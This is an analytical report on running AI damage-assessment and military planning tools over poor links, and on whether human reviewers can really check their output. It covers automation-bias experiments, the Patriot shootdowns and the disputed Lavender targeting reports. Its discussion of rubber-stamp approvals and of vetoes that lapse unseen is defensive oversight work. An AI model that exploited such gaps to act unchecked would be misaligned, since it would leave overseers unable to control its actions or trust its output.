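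Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 GB of pictures a day, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025). Moving 369 GB in a day takes about 34 Mbit/s continuously, or 103 Mbit/s if the link works for only eight hours. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023) counts 281 drone flights for Hurricane Ian in 2022. *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) reports that the wireless network couldn't cope, so data managers drove to the county's emergency operations centre every night. A car that delivers 369 GB of disks in two hours moves the data at an average of 410 Mbit/s, about four times the rate needed over the eight-hour link.

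Typhoon Sinlaku brought down internet and mobile networks in the Northern Mariana Islands in 2026. The drone company FlyGuys (2026) gathered about a terabyte of imagery there, which would take more than nine days to send at 10 Mbit/s. The company reports that it and its partner assessed 4,135 homes within ten days of landfall, and that the American Red Cross used the results to award grants. Its announcement gives the number of homes at each damage level but no error rate.

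Interruptions can delay an upload more than low speed does. Suppose a link drops at random, once an hour on average, and the software restarts each failed upload from the beginning. The chance of finishing the 3.13-hour Branford upload without a drop is *e*^(−3.13), or about 4 percent. The upload would take 22 hours on average, even if the link always came back at once. If the software sends the file in 10 MB pieces, it repeats at most eight seconds of work after each drop and still finishes in a little over three hours.

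### Where to run the model

Running the model in the field gives a faster answer whenever

*t*(near) < *S* / *B* + *t*(far),

where *S* is the size of the data, *B* is the speed of the link, and *t*(near) and *t*(far) are the times the model takes in each place. If a field computer needs ten minutes for the Branford pictures and a distant one needs no time at all, the link would have to carry 188 Mbit/s before sending them was as fast. A river gauge that reports a few bytes every five minutes is the opposite case, and there is little reason to put a model beside it.

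| | Send the raw data | Run the model in the field | Split the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours or days | Minutes | Minutes for the answer, hours for the full evidence |
| Power | The radio runs for hours | The crew has to power a fast computer | The crew powers the computer, and the radio runs briefly |
| Accuracy | A large model with specialists beside it, but crews may shrink the pictures | Sharp pictures, but perhaps a smaller model and no specialist | Sharp pictures, and a distant specialist can check doubtful cases |
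| Security | Every picture crosses the link and stays on a server | A thief who takes the laptop gets the model and the pictures | Less data crosses the link, but a thief can still take the laptop |
| Updating | Engineers replace one copy | Someone has to reach every laptop | Both halves have to stay compatible |

Processing data on a field computer can take less energy than uploading it by satellite. For example, a computer that draws 600 watts for ten minutes uses 100 watt-hours, while a satellite terminal that draws 75 watts for three hours of uploading uses 225. But the crew needs a source that can supply 600 watts, and after a bad storm it has to bring its own. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, 77 percent of the island lost power, according to Esri's *The Strongest Hurricane in Jamaica's History Met Its Match* (2026). Power is a stronger objection to a computer on board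 the drone, because it drains the battery that keeps the drone in the air.

Laptops that have been offline for different lengths of time may be running different versions of the model, so two crews may grade identical roofs differently. Each label should therefore include the model version.

A team that splits processing between the field and the cloud has to decide which steps to run in each place. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE DUCK Squad Expedites Typhoon Sinlaku Recovery* (2026) describes a department team that made 41 flights over Saipan after the typhoon. The team processed about 38,000 images, mostly in the field, stitched them into maps, and sent the maps to a cloud system whose models look for damaged electrical equipment. This split is reasonable on a fair connection, but a stitched map can still be several gigabytes, so on a poor link the crew should run the model in the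 field before sending anything.

### The system used at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

The best public evidence on these choices comes from CLARKE, a damage-assessment system built at Texas A&M University and used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first known case of emergency managers using such a system on drone pictures during a response.

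Mapping software first stitches the photographs into a map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The model grades each pixel for damage. The software then adds up the grades inside each building's outline, which comes from an existing Microsoft dataset, and gives the building a single label.

The researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it hadn't seen in training. Its macro F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. For each damage class, F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's labels for that class that are right and *R* is the share of buildings in the class that it finds. A class with *P* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.5 scores 0.55. Macro F1 is the average over all five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The model was much better than guessing but still often wrong, and the team checked every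 output by hand before passing it on.

The model ran on the researchers' computers, far from the storms. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but the pictures had taken about a day to become available.

The delay was about a day in every case, although the files ranged from 15 MB, which takes 12 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s, to 456 GB, which takes more than four days. Manzini and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to weak links, and the crews had to rely on satellite and cellular connections that carried more urgent traffic first. Waiting for a turn on the link probably mattered as much as its speed, and some of the delay at such disasters comes from people having to sleep, so a faster connection alone would not have solved the problem.

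Some managers could not use the results during Hurricane Debby because the team delivered map files that need specialist software, and the operations centre's only mapping specialist soon had too much to do. For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. Robin Murphy, one of the system's developers, told DroneLife (2025) that one agency says, "Just give me the spreadsheet", while another wants only the map overlays. Asking each agency what it needs before hurricane season, and opening a sample file on its own computers, takes much less work than discovering the problem during a disaster.

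### Reduced resolution and misplaced outlines

After Hurricane Helene, the crew at Dekle Beach, on the Florida coast, reduced the resolution of its map so that managers would get it sooner. This shrank the file to 15 MB and left each pixel covering 25.3 centimetres, compared with 1.65 centimetres in the map from nearby Mayo. A roof ten metres wide is about 600 pixels across at Mayo's resolution and 40 at Dekle Beach's. A person can still recognise a collapsed house at 40 pixels, so the smaller file was probably a good choice for the managers. But the researchers judged the model's labels invalid and did not send them.

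After the crew had gone home, the researchers obtained the original map and ran the model on both versions. The labels differed for 82.6 percent of buildings, which fits 38 of the 46. They also compared the labels before and after correcting the building outlines by hand, and 39.1 percent differed, which fits 18 of the 46. Misplaced outlines affect the labels because the software adds up whatever lies inside them, and half the area inside an outline that is a few metres off may be lawn.

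Both percentages compare the model's outputs with each other, so they are not error rates. Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1 percent as a loss of performance, which the comparison does not establish. On the test buildings, where the right answers were known, misplaced outlines lowered macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524. Many labels can change with little effect on the score, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Still, a manager who received two such lists for the same street would have good reason to distrust both.

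The total of 415 buildings probably includes the 46 at Dekle Beach, since the amount of data the researchers count for Helene equals the Mayo and Dekle Beach files combined. If so, the managers did not receive the labels for about one in nine of the assessed buildings during the response.

An agency can find the lowest usable resolution before the season. It takes pictures with known answers, shrinks and compresses them to each size a crew might send, and records the model's score at each size. It then writes the lowest acceptable resolution into the operating conditions and has the software reject anything below it. In the same test, the agency should also shift the building outlines by one, two and five metres. Users are unlikely to run these checks themselves. When the team trained 91 disaster practitioners, only one of their questions was about how well the model performed.

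Crews can also crop pictures instead of shrinking them. If a sharp picture of one house and its surroundings takes 300 kB, pictures of all 46 houses take 13.8 MB, slightly less than the blurred map of the whole area. Each crop needs a wide margin in case the outline is misplaced. Cropping removes everything between the houses, including any blocked roads, so managers may want the blurred map as well.

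### Results since 2024

The next two hurricane seasons provided few chances to test the system in the United States. No hurricane struck the country in 2025, according to Carolina Journal's *2025 saw Chantal but no hurricanes, as official season ends*. The only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in October as a Category 2 storm, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). No published results from Isaias have been found.

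The newest measurements come from an exercise on 19 May 2026, in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent maps to a central cell in Tallahassee. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* (2026) that the building and road models together took an average of 3.5 minutes per map. Uploading a map took roughly an hour, although nobody logged the exact times. The phone network was intact that day, so uploads would probably take longer in a real disaster.

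The building model labelled about 83 percent of buildings correctly (a micro F1 of 0.834). This score does not show an improvement on 0.554, because the two scores measure different things and come from different models. Only 31 of the 320 buildings in the exercise had any damage, so software that labelled every building "no damage" could have been right about as many as 289 of them, or 90 percent. Manzini and colleagues call the building assessment mature, but the evidence better supports their concession that the exercise was a weak test of the model.

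The road model labelled 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent. Misplaced road lines seem to have been the main cause, and the researchers concluded that the road model is not ready for use. Texas A&M University nevertheless promotes the system in *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), published in November, as a way to plan safer routes around damaged roads. Agencies should rely on the paper's findings instead.

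The researchers conclude that running the model in the field would save the most time. They also insist that someone skilled in machine learning check the output before managers see it, and warn that releasing it unchecked could count as negligent misrepresentation. Few drone crews include such a specialist. If the crew runs the model and a specialist elsewhere checks the results, the agency can still save most of that time, provided the specialist receives enough evidence over the link.

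### Sending the answer before the evidence

For the Branford flight, the crew could run the model on a laptop and send the results in this order:

1. the 44 kB list of labels;
2. a 100 kB picture of each building, or 22 MB in total, which takes 18 seconds at 10 Mbit/s and three minutes at 1 Mbit/s;
3. the full set of pictures, overnight or by car.

The managers' screens show the labels as unchecked until the specialist has compared them with the small pictures. If a label changes after the full pictures arrive, the software has to notify everyone who received the old one. Otherwise a search team may keep working from the first list.

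Sending data in this order requires a priority queue, which sends urgent items first regardless of when they arrived. Suppose a 7 GB map is already being sent over a 1 Mbit/s link when the list is ready. If the software finishes the map first, the list may wait almost 16 hours. If it splits the map into 1 MB pieces and checks for urgent items after each one, the list waits at most eight seconds. Low-priority data should keep a guaranteed share of the link, perhaps a tenth, because otherwise urgent traffic on a busy day will keep the evidence from being sent.

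To survive outages, the system also needs store and forward, in which each device keeps an item until the next device confirms receipt. The next device can be a satellite terminal, a relay on a hill or a laptop in a truck that passes twice a day. The crew needs enough disk space for the longest outage it expects. For example, a three-day outage at 369 GB a day requires 1.1 TB. The sender should also get a confirmation from the final recipient, because a relay can accept an item and then lose its own connection. If a confirmation goes missing, the sender will send the item again, so every item needs an identifier that lets the recipient discard duplicates.

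Delayed data can look new when it arrives, so a map made on Tuesday and delivered on Wednesday should show Tuesday's time in large type. At the hypothetical road-closure rate in the freshness table, a day-old map has a 38 percent chance of being wrong about any given road it shows as open. The map should also shade areas that have sent no data, because a district that has lost its link otherwise looks the same as one the storm missed.

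### Reconciling copies after a disconnection

People keep working while a link is down, and when it returns their copies of the same record may disagree. Many programs resolve this by keeping whichever version someone saved last. Suppose a driver with no signal marks a shelter "closed" at 14:10. At 14:30 a clerk, whose copy still shows the shelter as open, corrects its phone number. When the driver's tablet reconnects, the program keeps the clerk's whole entry because it is newer, so the driver's update is lost and the record lists the shelter as open.

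Merging each field separately fixes this case, since the driver and the clerk changed different fields. It doesn't help if both changed the status, and using timestamps to choose between the edits is risky because a tablet's clock may be wrong by half an hour. A safer method is to number every version of a field and record which version each edit started from. If the driver and the clerk both started from version 7, neither knew about the other's change, so the edits conflict and the software should mark the shelter's entry as disputed.

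Software can correctly merge offline changes to a quantity if each device records the amount added or removed instead of the new total. Suppose a shelter has 50 free places. While offline, one team takes 12 and records "38 left", and another takes 8 and records "42 left". The correct total is 30, so no rule for choosing between the two records can give the right answer. If the tablets record "took 12" and "took 8", the software can subtract both from 50.

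If two teams each assign 30 places in a 50-place shelter while the link is down, correcting the count afterwards is too late, because ten people are already on their way to a full shelter. The agency has to prevent this before the link fails, for example by giving each team 25 places that it can fill without asking. One team may then turn people away while the other still has space. That seems acceptable when the link is likely to fail, though a shared count works better on a good link.

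Syncing can also undo deletions. If the agency removes a demolished shelter from its list and a tablet reconnects after a week offline, the software may treat the tablet's old entry as a new one and restore it. The list should keep a marker of the deletion for longer than any tablet is likely to stay offline.

An agency can test in an afternoon how its system merges changes made offline. Staff put two tablets in flight mode, make conflicting changes to the same ten records, and reconnect the tablets one at a time. They then repeat the test, reconnecting the tablets in the opposite order, and compare the results with what a sensible dispatcher would want. The results should be the same in either order.

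### Military requirements for degraded links

Armed forces plan for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited (DDIL) communications. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, write in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) that scattered command posts, troops and autonomous machines will have to keep working towards the same goal under such conditions.

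An opponent makes the problem harder than a storm does because it can jam the link at the worst moment and locate a unit by its radio signals. A unit that sends raw pictures for three hours gives the opponent far more time to find it than one that sends a list in a fraction of a second. This favours running models with the forward unit, but an opponent may then capture the computer that holds the model and its data.

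The military practice of mission command offers one way to work without a link. A commander states the purpose and limits of an operation in advance, and subordinates then act without further orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) examine how far this can apply to machines and find that, for several of its principles, the answer depends on context. A human subordinate who loses contact can notice that a building on the target list is full of children, but software may have only its last copy of the list, so what it is allowed to do while cut off has to be settled beforehand.

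A programme could turn "resilient to DDIL" into requirements like these, with its own numbers:

- when a link returns after an outage, an order to stop goes out before all other traffic and arrives within five seconds;
- two command posts that have been apart for six hours hold identical lists of protected sites within one minute of reconnecting, and neither can approve a strike from the old list in the meantime;
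- every screen shows the time of last contact with each source;
- the model meets its accuracy requirement on video compressed to the lowest rate that the link allows.

Public results from a military field trial that measured any of this are hard to find. Madison and colleagues offer a research agenda and point out that existing methods for planning across many machines handle only simple communication limits, such as late messages or messages that reach only nearby machines. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined scenario. The hurricane deployments are better evidence of how a pipeline behaves on a bad link, although nobody was trying to jam the links. The May 2026 exercise could have provided more evidence if its organisers had cut the network for part of the day without telling the teams, and military exercises could do the same.

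## Planning human review when recommendations come faster than people can check

Even after a drone crew's damage labels get through on a bad link, the labels have to wait for a specialist to check them. It is safer to treat review as a stage with limited capacity than to plan only the computers and the link carefully and assume the specialist will keep up. The agency measures how many items one person can check properly in an hour and compares that with how many will arrive.

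### How long an alert waits

Suppose that after a flood, software looks for stranded families in drone video and sends each possible sighting to one reviewer. Alerts arrive at random, and a check takes one minute on average, though some take much longer. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its check is

*T* = 1 / (*m* − *a*),

where *m* is the number of checks the reviewer can make per hour (here 60) and *a* is the number of alerts that arrive per hour.

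| Alerts per hour | Average time to clear | One alert in 20 takes longer than | Reviewer is idle for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 min | 4.5 min | 67% of the time |
| 40 | 3 min | 9 min | 33% |
| 55 | 12 min | 36 min | 8% |
| 59 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 2% |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit | | 0% |

Going from 40 alerts an hour to 55 quadruples the average time to clear one. At 40 alerts an hour, the reviewer is idle for a third of the time, and that idle time keeps the delay short. If a manager fills it with other work, alerts will take longer to clear. Even a ten-minute break each hour raises the average at 40 alerts from three minutes to between five and six.

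A review backlog continues after the surge that caused it ends. If 90 alerts an hour arrive for two hours, a reviewer who can check 60 an hour falls 60 behind. If arrivals then drop to 40 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another three hours.

Two reviewers clear alerts faster from one shared list than from separate lists, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. At 110 alerts an hour, an alert takes 12 minutes on average to clear with separate lists and about six with a shared one.

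Maven's claimed output is 1,000 recommendations an hour. At that rate, twenty reviewers splitting the work would have at most 72 seconds for each recommendation, and giving each one a 15-minute check would take at least 250 reviewers.

Software changes can reduce reviewers' workload before a team hires more people. If a drone films the same family in 30 frames, the reviewer should get one alert. Raising the score needed to trigger an alert also reduces the workload, but reviewers will then miss some real cases that the software would have flagged at the lower score. The person responsible for the decision should therefore set the score, rather than a technician trying to shorten the queue.

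### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, with software that drafts battle plans. The experiments produced some of the few public measurements comparing such tools with military staff on the same problems.

In the second experiment, DASH-2, the tools and the staff had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. A commander's wait for a first set of options fell by a factor of 120.

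Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. An officer can reject at a glance a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, but someone has to know the sensors and check the forecast to notice that the sensor is wrong.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be right if the staff's plans also contained many errors. According to the official account, a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid plans from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

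Checking can use up all the time such a tool saves. The software finished 15 minutes and 52 seconds before the staff, which leaves about 95 seconds to check each of its ten plans. If a proper check takes three minutes, all ten take half an hour. Staff who wrote three plans by hand and spent three minutes checking each would finish in 25 minutes.

It is quicker to check the plans one at a time and stop at the first valid one. If 70 percent are valid, this takes 1.4 checks on average, or a little over four minutes, which keeps most of the time saved. But the officer no longer compares ten options, which was one of the reasons for generating them. And if the check catches only half of the faulty plans, about 18 percent of accepted plans will be faulty (0.15 / 0.85).

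Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions and show people the top few, so it would rule out nearly all of them without human review.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public-affairs article by Henley, reports more impressive results from DASH-3. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97 percent of them viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed.

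Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved matters such as a drifting Navy vessel, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
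- People and software got the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the winning tool had cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form the tool could use.
- None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting a plan is one of 13 steps towards an executable one.

The comparison also leaves out some of the effects of weather. The simulation could not model weather fully, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error, which came from DASH-2, involved weather.

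Comparing the best tool with people in general also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose six tools each have a true validity of 85 percent, and evaluators judge 30 plans from each. The highest score among the six will be about 93 percent on average, by luck alone. A fair test would pick the winner on one set of problems and score it on another.

Still, the gap between 48 and 97 percent is too large to be luck, and it is good evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat tired, hurried people on unfamiliar problems. But none of these accounts gives the number of faulty plans that officers caught, and a commander needs that number to know what human review adds. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time may be harder to supervise than one that is right 70 percent of the time, because only about one plan in 33 is faulty and a reviewer can easily stop expecting errors.

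### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe the most relevant recent experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

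The members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of the easier trials. Overall, the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that its testing was unfinished. This information made almost no difference to the public.

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public and about 50 percent expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Both explanations are reasons to make sure that reviewers can do the job without the software.

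Even experts can give up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

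To measure how far each expert moved, researchers in this field use the weight of advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an engineer thinks a storm has destroyed 20 percent of a village, the software estimates 60 percent, and the engineer settles on 40, the engineer has given the software's estimate a weight of 0.5. That weight is reasonable if the software is as good as the engineer and uses different evidence, but it is a bad sign if the software is worse or if both worked from the same blurred photograph. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did.

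*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. The 27 radiologists first saw ten cases in which the supposed AI was always right. In the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. The most experienced readers' accuracy was 82.3 percent when the AI was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced readers, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The first ten cases probably contributed by giving the readers a reason to trust the advice, as a month of correct recommendations from a real system would for its reviewers.

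*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in what they judged. Boredom and lack of incentive may therefore explain part of the effect. But the pathologists and radiologists were also specialists working in their own fields, so it would be unwise to rely on expertise alone.

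Asking reviewers how much they trust recommendations is a poor substitute for testing whether they reject incorrect ones. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

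The design of the review screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If approving a rooftop alert takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with six fields, the agency is giving reviewers an incentive to approve, because approving saves them time. Both choices should take the same number of clicks.

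People can also reject correct advice. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Training that only teaches people to distrust software would make this kind of error more likely.

### Measuring what a check catches

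An agency can run its own version of these experiments by planting wrong alerts among real ones and sending alerts faster until reviewers start to miss the wrong ones. The table shows what the agency might find if 10 percent of alerts are wrong and reviewers never reject a correct one. The shares of errors caught are invented.

| Time per check | Errors caught | Approved alerts that are wrong | Reviewers needed for 1,000 alerts an hour |
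|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 90% | 1.1% | 34 |
| 1 min | 80% | 2.2% | 17 |
| 30 s | 50% | 5.3% | 9 |
| 15 s | 20% | 8.2% | 5 |

With five reviewers, an agency could truthfully say that a person approves every alert, but 8.2 percent of approved alerts would be wrong, compared with 10 percent without review. The owner of the decision should first set the acceptable error rate, then use the table to find how many reviewers it requires.

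Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the system's real ones. If testers plant pictures of cars labelled as families, reviewers will catch them all, and the agency won't learn whether they notice when the model mistakes blankets and water tanks for people. A tester must also remove each planted alert before a helicopter takes off.

The trials are worth repeating during normal operation, perhaps with one planted error in every 200 alerts. Reviewers then see errors often enough to keep expecting them, and the agency can detect fatigue from a falling catch rate before reviewers miss a real error. For a small sample of alerts, the agency can also hide the software's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. This keeps them in practice at judging alerts themselves and shows how far they shift towards the software's answer once they see it.

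### Four ways to arrange the review

When an agency receives more alerts than its reviewers can check, it can let some wait, act on some without checking them, or decide beforehand which ones need checking.

| Arrangement | Works when | Fails when | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Waiting does little harm and reviewers keep up | People come to harm in the queue, or reviewers approve without looking | The evidence and its date, a source that the model did not use, and the time left |
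| Supervision with veto | A missed action does more harm than a wrong one, and a person can stop the action in time | The time runs out before anyone looks, or the stop order doesn't arrive | Pending actions sorted by deadline and possible harm, and confirmation that a stop order worked |
| Review of uncertain cases only | The model's scores separate easy cases from hard ones | The model is confidently wrong | The reason for the doubt, and a random sample of the cases that the software passed |
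| Limits set in advance | Nobody could review in time, and the worst result within the limits is tolerable | Conditions change and the limits no longer fit them | How much of each limit the software has used, and whether the assumptions behind it still hold |

*Prior approval* suits cash payments, because a family can wait a few hours for $50. If the queue grows, people complain about the delay, so the failure is visible. A reviewer who has started approving recommendations without checking them is much harder to detect, because the queue moves faster and the figures improve.

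*Supervision with veto* can hide the fact that a reviewer is overloaded. Suppose the flood software sends a boat to each sighting unless the reviewer cancels the trip within ten minutes. In the queueing model above, the share of boats that leave before the reviewer has finished checking rises from about 4 percent at 40 alerts an hour to 43 percent at 55. The log shows no vetoes for those trips, just as it would if the reviewer had agreed with them. The software should record whether the reviewer opened each case and count the unopened ones separately.

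Reviewing only the uncertain cases saves the most labour. Suppose a regional flood produces 1,000 alerts an hour and the model gives high confidence scores to about 800 of them. Five reviewers can handle the other 200. If 1 percent of the high-confidence alerts are wrong, eight errors an hour go unchecked, which the agency may accept. Then fog comes in and the error rate among those alerts rises to 10 percent, or 80 errors an hour, but the confidence scores stay the same. The reviewers' workload doesn't change either, so they have no sign that the error rate has risen.

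Reviewers can fix much of this by also checking a random sample of the confident alerts. If they check 16 each hour, they will find an error about every six hours in clear weather and more than one an hour in fog. The arrangement also depends on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty, which is a separate technical problem.

*Limits set in advance* are the only choice for earthquake alerts, which leave no time for review. They also suit decisions where the agency can cap the total harm. If the cash software can pay at most two districts overnight without approval, an error unnoticed until morning costs at most $200,000. A limit on each payment alone would not cap the total, because the software could make thousands of small mistaken payments overnight.

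One pipeline can use several of these arrangements. The flood office might let software text a warning to people in a mapped flood zone within set limits, let it send boats while a person supervises and can veto, and require a person's approval before it diverts a helicopter from another rescue. Because the same model may inform all three actions, the arrangement for each should depend on the action and the harm it could cause.

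### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Official inquiries examined both incidents, so they are better documented than any recent case of AI-supported targeting. The software used programmed rules rather than a learned model, but the crews, like people reviewing machine-learning recommendations, had very little time to judge a machine's classification.

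The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system displayed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the aircraft an identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

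A person therefore made the decision, but almost everything that could have corrected the classification was missing:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them.
- The jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew could not see.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.
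- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace.

The crew checked a second source by requesting the identification signal, but no reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

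The system classified the other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, calculates that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Earlier operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who in one sense did what their training and the Patriot culture had taught them. He traces the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

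The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, described a largely automatic operating protocol and crews trained to trust the software. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A system that misclassified just one flight in 20,000 would have made about two errors, and most crews would never have seen one.

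An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also pointed to the operators' training, which had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

Slowing the whole system down would have created a different danger, that of missing real missiles. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with no damage from any of the nine missiles. In 1991, a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans, according to The Register (2004). The board recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training to make that control useful. It also wanted training with confusing scenarios and surprises, which is similar to planting errors among a reviewer's alerts.

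### The claims about Lavender

The most disputed recent case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. It reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people at one point. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. One officer claimed to have served as a "rubber stamp", spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

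The sources also claimed that the system was 90 percent accurate. According to Ynetnews, they said the army had measured this on a random sample and then approved wide use. If the figure meant that 10 percent of the people on the list did not belong there, 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. Checking whether a target is male would remove almost none of the wrongly listed men.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and officers must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

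Outsiders can test only parts of either account. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' claims, and most press reports of the 20-second checks repeat the same investigation. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Their view is based on later newspaper reporting, so it isn't conclusive either.

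The army's claim that it has no predictive system is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the army used such tools.

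A directive that requires independent examination also doesn't show how long analysts spent on each examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, they would take 18,500 hours, or 37 ten-hour days for a team of 50. Records of how many analysts the army assigned, and for how many hours, would settle much of the argument, but no such figures are public.

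If the brief checks did happen, automation bias may not fully explain them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that fatigue and pressure to produce targets would also have contributed. Better training would do little to reduce the pressure created by a quota.

### Whether approval amounts to control

In April 2026 Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports this statement and points out that it commits the Pentagon to little. The law makes commanders responsible for their decisions about lethal targeting but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

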